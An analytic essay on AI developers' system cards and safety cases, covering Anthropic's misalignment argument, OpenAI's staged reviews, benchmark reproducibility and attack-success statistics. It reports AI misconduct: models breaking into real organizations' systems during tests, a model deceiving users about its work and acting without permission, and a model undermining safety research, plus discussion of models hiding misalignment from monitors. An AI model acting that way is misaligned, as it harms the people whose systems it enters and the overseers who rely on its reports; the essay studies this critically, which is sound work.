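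Claim 1 concerns "covert capabilities", by which Anthropic means a model's ability to deliberately undermine the methods the company uses to oversee it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. In several of them, it treats the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only if a misaligned model would have trouble hiding.

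An example with invented numbers shows how much a mistake about one premise can matter. Suppose the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 1%, and the safeguards would miss 40% of the resulting harm. The expected harm is then 0.4% of a full catastrophe. If models are better at hiding misalignment than Anthropic believes, its clean test results are weaker evidence, and the chance might really be 10%. The safeguards would also miss more of the harm, perhaps 90%. The expected harm would then be 9% of a full catastrophe, more than 20 times as high.

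The most damaging objection to Claim 1 and the claims that rely on it comes from Anthropic's own record. Its models broke into real organizations' systems three times during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic learned of this only from a later review of 141,006 test runs, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. thezvi therefore asks whether the company would notice if its models were misbehaving. The break-ins don't show that a model can hide its intentions, since nobody may have been looking. But a misaligned model could go unnoticed without hiding anything if nobody is looking, so the argument also depends on how well Anthropic monitors its models.

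Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, including that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. According to thezvi, the company concedes versions of his objections in several places but still reaches the same conclusions. This is a little harsh, because Anthropic's uncertainty did affect its rating of the risk from the eight pathways. The claims alone would have supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain, and thezvi agrees with that rating.

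A critic can reject parts of an argument and still accept its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. If Anthropic had published only the rating, the two would have seemed to agree completely.

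### Updating the argument by its differences

Anthropic doesn't repeat the whole argument in each system card. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released after Opus 5.5, it went through the claims and stated what had changed. The new model was better at acting covertly, but not by enough, in Anthropic's view, to overturn Claim 1. The model's greater abilities also weakened sub-claim 3.4, which relies on Anthropic's alignment tests, and sub-claim 4.4, which in turn weakened Claims 3 and 4. The company left the other five claims as they were. It said its conclusions still held because they were "overdetermined", meaning they had more support than they needed.

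thezvi likes the format but fears that it will keep an argument alive after its premises have weakened, because Anthropic can dismiss each change as marginal. If each of five releases raised a risk by a fifth, no single card would report much of a change, but the risk would end up about two and a half times as high as at the start.

One reply is that frequent releases leave little choice, since few people would read a new 186-page report every three weeks. thezvi accepts this for now, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. Anthropic also publishes a full report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and thezvi found almost everything in the August report meaningfully new. The numbering also lets anyone keep a list of the claims that Anthropic has weakened since the last full report.

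These are good replies to the worry about drift, but they don't justify the word "overdetermined". Extra reasons help only if one mistake can't undermine them all, and several of Anthropic's depend on Claim 1. Sub-claim 3.1, for instance, relies on Anthropic having seen no severe misalignment in earlier models, and assumes that it would have seen any that existed. It is also odd that Claim 5 didn't change. It argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch at least one. A model that is better at acting covertly should be harder to catch. The effect may be small, but if so, Anthropic should explain why.

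### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI itself has begun to use the term "safety case". In September 2026 it called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It acknowledged that it would be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. A new aircraft wing usually behaves like earlier wings of a similar design, but a new model may do things its predecessor never did.

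By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment among employees, and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before advancing to the next stage.

OpenAI's argument for safety changes between research and deployment. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies heavily on containment and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees or customers are using a model, the model has access to more systems, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. A critic should therefore ask whether a model in research can get out and what a released model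 would do with its access.

Reviews during research also cover the danger that a model causes harm before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and even a perfect system card on release day would have come too late to prevent it.

OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. This works best if the layers don't share a weakness. OpenAI says monitoring works better when a model states its intentions, such as a plan to cheat, in its written reasoning. A model that left them out could weaken the monitoring and also look better aligned than it was.

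OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so it is unclear how often either will happen. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI's September proposal would be enough, but that it would be far better than current practice if the company fully carried it out.

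### Why the arguments may get worse

Some people who value system cards as arguments expect their quality to fall. If AI speeds up AI research, developers will have less time to write each card, and may test earlier checkpoints to meet the schedule. Critics will also have less time to find a mistake before it matters. Developers may also let AI systems write more of the text. This could be most harmful when the systems are only just good enough, because developers would rely on them and a hurried editor may miss their errors.

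Each argument may also depend more on private information. As a company's research speeds up, it will have more secrets and stronger competitive and security reasons to keep them. Anthropic's interviews about who was responsible for its recent advances are an early example of such private evidence.

The most serious concern is that developers will have more reason to mislead as models become more dangerous. An honest description of the risk becomes more likely to lead a government to order a slowdown, just when the company thinks falling behind would do the most damage. The company might then play down the danger when describing it to governments at home and abroad, to the public and even to its own employees, who could object.

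Other developments could make system cards more reliable. AI systems could repeat experiments, vary them and read far more transcripts than people can. Companies may put more effort into cards as more depends on them, and governments, rivals and independent researchers will have more reason to read them closely. So far the evidence is mixed. The Mythos Preview card needed four corrections the day after it came out, but Anthropic's argument in August was far easier to challenge than a bare rating would have been. The worry about deception is mostly a prediction about how companies will behave under pressures they haven't fully faced yet.

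Those who make this prediction want outsiders to review each card as it comes out. A reviewer would ask whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and whether those premises are realistic and agree with the best available science. The reviewer would also look for obvious errors and other explanations of the results. For example, a model's written reasoning might not reflect how it reached its answer. If the developer used someone else's test, the reviewer could ask the test's designers how they interpret the score.

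Reviewers could also keep a public list of the most useful improvements and discuss it with the companies' employees. When a developer relies on private tests, reviewers could press the developer to show the transcripts and code to someone independent. As cards grow longer and deadlines shorter, reviewers may need help from AI, and developers could give them access to the developers' best internal models.

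### When criticism falls on the companies that disclose

Scrutiny of system cards could discourage companies from publishing them. A poor card gives critics something to quote, and if they criticize it more harshly than they criticize a company for publishing nothing, other companies will learn to publish nothing. A poor card is still better than none, because readers can find its faults and ask for better evidence.

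Anthropic drew public attention when it disclosed in its August report that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the report. After Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins, members of Congress wrote to ask for more information. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, they complained that the company had not fully answered whether there were other incidents, or how close one of its models had come to obtaining funds.

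These were fair criticisms of real lapses, and the questions from Congress could get the public more information. But someone who judged companies by their headlines might conclude that Anthropic was more careless than a rival that had never looked for such lapses. By contrast, the report moderately improved thezvi's opinion of Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. He added that this assumes Anthropic hadn't left out the worst.

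A critic can reduce the problem by asking the same questions of companies that have disclosed less. After criticizing Anthropic for the break-ins, for example, a reviewer could ask every other major developer whether it had searched its own test runs for similar incidents, how many runs it had checked, and what it had found. A company's refusal to answer would then count against it.

Companies differ in how much criticism they will tolerate. In a reply reprinted by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that something would be wrong if companies as large as his weren't harshly criticized almost every day. He also counted Anthropic's long model cards among the things it had done for safety at a commercial cost. A company less willing to be criticized could publish the minimum. SB 53 stops the largest developers from publishing nothing, but it requires only summaries, so most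 of the detail that critics would need to attack a developer's argument is still voluntary.

### The result that would have changed the decision

A developer's argument for release is easiest to test when the developer names a result that would have led it to withhold the model. Reporting standards and disclosure laws don't quite call for this. STREAM calls for developers to report what evidence would have changed a conclusion about a model's capability, and SB 53 requires a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Readers still wouldn't know what would have prevented release, because a developer could conclude that a model had a dangerous capability and release it anyway with stronger safeguards.

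A developer might write, "If the model had hidden a forbidden action from our monitors in more than 2% of trials, we would not have released it. It did so in 0.3%." A critic could argue that 2% is too high, or that the trials were too easy. If the next model scored 1.9%, readers would know how close it was to the limit. If the limit were raised to 5% before the release of a model that scored 3%, the developer would have to explain why.

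Test results sometimes change release decisions. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to thezvi's account of a *Wall Street Journal* interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Without a limit set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the model was too dangerous to release or just a disappointing product. They also can't tell how much worse GPT-6 Astra would have had to be for OpenAI to withhold it too.

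Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview has a section headed "Observations that could change our risk assessment", and in August Anthropic identified Claim 1 as the premise whose failure would undermine many others. But a change in the assessment need not change the decision, and thezvi still had to ask what results in biology or cybersecurity would have changed Anthropic's mind about Mythos 5.2.

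A company can also revise a limit once a model reaches it. thezvi says he takes safety frameworks seriously but no longer literally. He would expect a developer to change or get around a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it was technically below it. He accepts that rules sometimes need to be relaxed, but wants companies to keep to them even when that has some downside, especially when a release is pending.

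## Whether outsiders can rerun the tests a card reports

A limit that a developer announces in advance is useful only if the score compared with it is correct. The most direct way to check a score is to rerun the test. Outsiders need much more than an account with the developer to do this, and what they can get varies from test to test.

### What a rerun needs

The table lists eight things that have to match. A token is a word or part of a word, and companies measure and charge for text in tokens.

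| What has to match | Why it matters | What an ordinary customer can get |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Another version of the model may have different abilities | Usually the released version, until the developer changes or withdraws it |
| Test items | Other questions may be easier or harder | Public benchmarks, but not private ones |
| Harness | Tools and memory can change a score greatly | Public harnesses, but seldom a developer's own |
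| Settings | More reasoning effort or room for a longer answer can raise a score | Most of them, if the developer states what it used |
| Grader | Human experts and AI judges may mark the same answer differently | Answer keys and public scoring programs, and an AI judge while it remains on sale, but seldom the original experts |
| Number of attempts | A model with ten tries at a task will solve it more often than one with a single try | Any number, if the developer states how many it allowed |
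| Budget | A cap on time, tokens or money can end an attempt early | Whatever the customer can afford |
| Safeguards | A refusal usually counts as a failure | The standard safeguards, switched on |

The released model is usually the easiest of these to get. OpenAI, for instance, planned to offer GPT-6 Astra through its API and to paying ChatGPT users within days of launch. But the developer may have tested a different version. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests of the 5.1 models on Mythos 5.1, not on Fable 5.1, the more restricted version that the public gets. Outside testers with early access may also get a version that differs from the released one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

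Test settings take little work to report, but a card can easily get them wrong. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic first said Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "max effort". Two days later it corrected this to "high effort". It also corrected the model's name from Mythos to Fable on figures in three sections. Someone who started a rerun on release day would have used the wrong setting and might have got a lower score without knowing why.

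Customers can also rerun tests only while the developer still offers the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It has also promised to keep the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists, so outsiders could in principle still rerun tests after a model is retired, but only with Anthropic's help. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 and test it later.

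Notice periods don't cover emergencies. When a US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company shut both models off for all users. Any researcher rerunning tests on either model would have had to stop.

### Trying to test Claude Fable 5

Several organizations tried to test Fable 5 before the shutdown, and most had trouble with its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some sensitive topics in place of Fable 5. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Benchmarks contain far more advanced biology and security questions than ordinary conversations do, so testers ran into the safeguards more often.

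*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports that evaluators using the API got a refusal when the filter flagged a question, unless they had chosen to let Opus 4.8 try it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log. A tester who read only the answers could have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

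Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, dealt with the problem by publishing two sets of scores. One included the answers from Opus 4.8, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model's rank on that test from second to 94th.

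Neither GPQA score measures what Fable 5 could do by itself. The higher one includes another model's answers, and the lower one counts questions that never reached Fable 5 as wrong answers. Only Anthropic could switch the filter off and measure Fable 5 alone. Someone worried about a thief stealing the model needs a score without the filter, and someone deciding whether to buy access needs a score with it. *The Batch* therefore seems too pessimistic when it suggests that even switching the filter off wouldn't settle the matter, because the unfiltered score would describe a model the public can't use and the filtered score might go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusted the filter. To check a figure in a card, an outsider needs whichever setup Anthropic used to get it.

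The testers also had secrets to protect. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms because they would have exposed its private questions. It offered to post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them, but here it also prevented an independent result.

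One safeguard could have misled outside testers without their knowledge. Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had written in the card that it would identify requests aimed at developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. An outsider testing the model's skill at AI research might therefore have got a low score and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, or that the model was less dangerous than it was. If the model had refused instead, the tester would at least have known that something had interfered with the test. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible.

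### Simula's analysis of the same card

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined how Anthropic reported its tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They compared the system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models themselves. Their findings, summarized in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, cover whether outsiders could repeat the results and how Anthropic presented them.

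Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods. Others required a large computing budget or a setup that Anthropic does not offer through its public API. Outsiders with enough money could cover the computing, but they could not buy the internal software.

These problems are common to the industry, and Simula judged Anthropic more open than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' models and about contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test's own questions or answers. A rerun can't detect contamination, because a model that has memorized the answers will probably get the same inflated score every time. Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, so its lead on this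 point had narrowed.

Simula criticized the presentation more harshly. In a test that Anthropic reported in the card, the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning it worked against attempts to test its own behavior. The model and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injections, which are malicious instructions that change how the model responds to a user's request, and it handled self-harm risks less well. Simula's researchers complained that Anthropic had reported these declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

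Rerunning the tests could not settle this complaint, because Simula accepts that Anthropic reported the results and disagrees with their emphasis. A reader can judge the emphasis by comparing the card's summary with its details. The base rate matters because a sevenfold increase could take a behavior from 1% of trials to 7%, or from 10% to 70%, and the second would deserve a much more alarming headline. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regards the pattern as industry-wide.

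Anthropic does not appear to have replied to Simula publicly. It apologized for the hidden safeguard, which Simula also criticized, but it did so in response to the wider outcry. The apology did not address Simula's complaints about private test methods and reassuring headlines.

### How often readers get enough information

Simula looked closely at one card. Other researchers have tried to count how often developers publish enough for someone else to check a claim.

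*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) is the most direct attempt to answer this question. Chaudhury took 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers, scored each claim on six points, and asked whether a reader could validate it using only the information released alongside it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or readers lacked access to something the test required.

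Chaudhury calls this a proof of concept. He designed the scoring system himself, and another person might have chosen different claims or scored some of them differently. His figure also covers only what developers published. He did not rerun the tests, so some of the 13 verifiable claims might be wrong and some of the other 48 might be accurate.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule got a higher figure from a larger and different sample of 412 claims, drawn from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public testing project that began at Stanford. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Mahule's 38.1% isn't comparable with Chaudhury's figure, because "well supported" on Mahule's three-point scale may be easier to achieve than "directly verifiable"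 on Chaudhury's. But the weak result for safety claims fits the complaint by Vishwarupe and colleagues that developers provide the least evidence for the claims that matter most.

Checking whether a result includes its test settings is less subjective than judging claims. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a database of 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and checked which basic settings each record included. For most tests they looked only for the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the maximum length of an answer. Of 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, 202 lacked at least one of these two settings.

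Outside organizations reported 186 of the 213 results and OpenAI reported only 27, so this figure is not a judgment of OpenAI's card for GPT-5. The missing temperature matters less for GPT-5 than for many models, because OpenAI did not let API customers change it. The missing maximum length matters more, since a low limit can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. The database may also lack settings that the original reports included, because Reuel and colleagues collected many results from leaderboards and community contributions.

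In the database, Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported the same model's results on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained none. Both groups reported the settings poorly, but the difference undermines any assumption that developers must be the more careful reporters because they know their models best.

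Tests of agents need more description because the model takes many steps and uses tools. For these tests, Reuel and colleagues also looked for the evaluation's plan and limits, but found neither in any record. Even a record with every setting they looked for might not allow an exact rerun, because they did not check for details such as the hardware.

In their database, only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than five percentage points in 94 of 181 cases. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of these differences may be database errors, because the software that matched differently spelled benchmark names was right only 77.4% of the time in a check of 200.

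One developer's card is little help in checking another's. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) compares 22 cards and finds that developers often test different things. Even when they use the same benchmark, they may choose different versions, tools or settings, so two companies can publish long tables of results with few directly comparable scores.

Transparency may also be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect the new questions and companies added that year. The companies tended to disclose which capabilities and risks they had tested but said too little about their methods. The large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid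 a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

### When two testers get different scores

Published settings matter because independent scores are sometimes close to a developer's and sometimes not. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the benchmark of command-line work. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, got 60% in its own run. Anthropic's figure was lower, and as OpenAI's competitor it had a reason to prefer a low one, but the gap of 2.1 points is small. If a benchmark had 100 tasks and each tester ran it once, that gap would be about two tasks, and a model can easily pass two more tasks in one run than in the next.

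The two testers' results are about as close as anyone could expect, but this is an easy case because outsiders can test Astra through its API, and Terminal-Bench doesn't require Anthropic's private questions or software. The agreement is evidence that Anthropic reported a competitor's capability score fairly, but it does little to show whether an outsider could confirm a developer's own test for biological weapons.

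Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are much further apart, even though one organization measured both. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000, and 99.9% with another harness, in a run that cost $19,000.

The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. The standard one lets Astra carry forward notes it chooses to keep while playing. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. If its reasoning is discarded after every move, a model that works out that red tiles are dangerous may have to work it out again.

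The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites a run that shows how much the harness affects Astra's score. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it said it was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Sol had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standardized approach, without company-specific settings,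 to keep comparisons between companies fair.

A customer who can use the memory features would want to know how well Astra performs with them. Someone comparing Astra with other companies' models needs them all tested under the same conditions. Many news outlets mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from the Provider Adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage made the same mistake.

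The 62.7% and 99.9% scores don't contradict each other. An outsider who read a claim of 99.9% and got about 63% would need to check the harness before accusing anyone of exaggeration. An ordinary customer couldn't repeat either run exactly, because ARC Prize keeps the scored games private.

### Three successes in ten runs, then six

Scores can also differ even when every item on the list matches, because a model may take different steps each time it attempts a task. With only a few runs, chance can produce a large difference.

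The UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated cyberattack, and the model completed the attack in three runs. A newer checkpoint later completed it in six of ten runs. These results alone don't establish that the model had become twice as good at hacking.

To see whether ten runs can support that conclusion, imagine that each checkpoint has a true success rate, the share of attacks it would complete over thousands of runs. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for this rate. The method behind it is designed to produce ranges that contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. If p is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs, its two ends are:

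(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For three successes in ten runs, p is 0.3 and the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 60%. For six successes, the formula gives (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31% to 83%.

The two ranges overlap from 31% to 60%, so both checkpoints could have a true rate of, for example, 45%. Overlapping ranges don't rule out a real difference, however, and a more direct test is to ask how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. If the 20 results, nine of them successes, were shuffled and split into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

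The data therefore don't show whether the model improved between checkpoints or the difference was due to chance. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a standard test on ten runs of each checkpoint would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

More runs would help. Researchers often plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using the 5% standard for significance. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two true rates and p̄ for their average. The number of runs needed for each checkpoint is then approximately:

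n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With true rates of 30% and 60%, this comes to 42 runs of each checkpoint. Smaller improvements need many more.

| True rate of the older checkpoint | True rate of the newer checkpoint | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 42 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 |

Rerunning a test can be expensive. At launch, Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens that Fable 5 read and $50 for every million it wrote. If one attempt at a long attack involved reading 20 million tokens and writing 2 million, it would cost $300 before any discounts, and 42 runs on each of two similarly priced checkpoints would cost about $25,000. Fable 5's safeguards would probably block the attack, so an outsider would also need permission to use a less restricted model.

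Even with enough runs, a tester would learn only that the success rate had changed. To attribute the change to the new checkpoint, they would have to keep the harness, the budget and everything else on the list the same.

Small samples cause the opposite problem when someone tries to reproduce a result. Suppose a developer reports three successes in ten runs and an outsider repeats the test with ten more. By the card-shuffling test, the outsider could get anything from zero to eight successes without differing significantly from the developer's result. Almost any outcome would count as consistent, so saying the result had been reproduced would mean very little. A developer that wants others to be able to check its score has to publish the method and also run the test enough times that a rerun could contradict the score.

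### A preregistered rerun of card claims

None of the audits above measures how often a claim in a system card holds up when someone reruns the test. Chaudhury and Mahule judged what developers had published, and Reuel and colleagues counted settings. Reuel and colleagues also found some models with several scores, but those cases were not chosen to represent the claims in cards. It would be better to choose a sample of claims, try to rerun the test behind each one, and publish every outcome, as psychologists did with 100 published studies.

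The team would need to preregister its plan so that it couldn't drop awkward claims or decide afterwards what counted as agreement. This would be new for most of the field. Reuel and colleagues' records had an entry for a link to a preregistered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

The team might list every numerical claim in the cards that the major developers publish over six months, then draw 100 at random. It should reserve a fixed share of the sample for safety claims, because a purely random draw might be mostly coding and mathematics scores. For each claim, it would state in advance how many runs to do and how large a difference would count as a failure. If the developer's own result came from only ten runs, the team would record that the claim was too imprecise to test properly.

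It would then try to repeat each test using an ordinary paid account. It would have to start soon after each release, before the developer adjusted the safeguards or withdrew the model. When it couldn't run a test, it would record which of the eight items was missing. Developers could point out misunderstandings by a set deadline, but they couldn't remove a claim from the sample.

A sample of 100 would give a useful but rough answer. If the team reproduced 50 of the claims, the Wilson interval for all the claims on the list would run from about 40% to 60%. Chaudhury's 13 verifiable claims out of 61 would give an interval of about 13% to 33%, even if the 61 were a random sample. The interval for safety claims alone would be wider than for the whole sample, so a team interested mainly in safety should draw more of them.

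The plan should also say how the team will report claims it could not test. Suppose it could run only 30 of the 100 tests and got consistent results in 27 of them. Developers could truthfully say that 90% of the tested claims held up, and critics that outsiders confirmed only 27% of the sample. The 90% is evidence of how accurately developers report the tests that outsiders can repeat, while the 27% shows how much of what they publish a customer can confirm. If almost all the untested claims were about safety, the 90% would be good evidence for the developers' benchmark tables but weak evidence for their safety results.

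Finally, the team could ask the developers for whatever was missing. Checking some claims might take only a prompt or an effort setting, which a developer could supply in an afternoon. Checking others might take a dangerous set of questions or a model without safeguards, and a better-written card would not be enough for that.

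## Whether a repeated result would support the card's safety conclusion

If the team got everything it asked for, reran all 100 tests and matched every score, that would be strong evidence that developers report their tests accurately. It wouldn't establish that their models are safe, because a test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing.

Such a test lacks validity. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define validity as the extent to which an instrument measures what it purports to measure. They imagine testers who count an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two testers would agree on the score, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

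One of Anthropic's biology tests has a less obvious version of this fault. The model designs fragments of DNA, and software scores them on five criteria, including whether they would pass DNA suppliers' safety screening. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten target pathogens. Anthropic warned in the Fable 5.1 card that the software may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that wouldn't work biologically, and Anthropic plans to drop the test. An outsider who also got one out of ten would reproduce the result without learning whether the design would work.

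### From a score to a release decision

Several steps separate a test score from a decision to release a model. The table shows these steps for two scores from the Fable 5.1 card, with an assumption that each step requires. The scores come from long tasks in which the model plans how to obtain a virus. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable.

| Step | What Anthropic concluded | What has to be true |
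|---|---|---|
| Test | Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 | The scoring is correct, and the tested version resembles the released one |
| Capability | The model is good at planning this kind of work | Written answers are a fair guide to how useful the model would be in a laboratory |
| Threat | It may significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon | Such people are held back by a lack of knowledge more than by a lack of materials or practical skill |
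| Threshold | Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities | CB-1 is the right point at which to require stronger safeguards |
| Safeguards | Filters, access controls and security against theft keep the risk low | The safeguards are switched on, and attackers can't get around them |
| Release | The remaining risk is acceptable | The benefits justify a risk that Anthropic calls "still not negligible" |

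A perfect rerun would confirm only the scores in the first row. How much the later assumptions matter depends on whether the conclusion is that the model has dangerous capabilities or that the risk is low. Anthropic isn't certain that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but treats it as having them, so if the virology tasks overstate the model's skill, the result is some unnecessary safeguards. The claim that the risk is low depends mainly on those safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in August that they had failed to run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

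The reasoning is reversed for CB-2, the capability concerning novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of it. If the tests understate what the model can do, this conclusion may be wrong, and repeating the tests would not reveal the error.

The threshold step is hard to check because developers usually define thresholds in words. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. No test score translates directly into "many" or "hardened", so OpenAI has to decide what those words mean for each model.

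### Attempts, judges and the wrong questions

Developers often measure safeguards by an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which testers get a harmful answer. Chouldechova and her colleagues at Microsoft argue that people often compare these rates when they shouldn't. A comparison is fair only if the rates measure the same thing and measure it accurately.

In one published comparison that they examined, a new method of attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The researchers had generated 392 answers per request for the new method and judged the most promising one. For the older method, they had judged a single answer. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

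1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. A developer could truthfully report either that its model resists 99% of attempts or that a persistent attacker will almost always succeed. The 1% rate is useful for judging the risk from a casual user, but the 98% rate matters more for a determined attacker. Reproducing the 89% and the 31% exactly would still not show which method was more effective.

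Even with the same number of attempts, errors in judging the answers can create a false difference between two systems. The judge is usually another AI model that labels each answer as harmful or not. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each produce harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the judge's labels put the rate of harmful answers at 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

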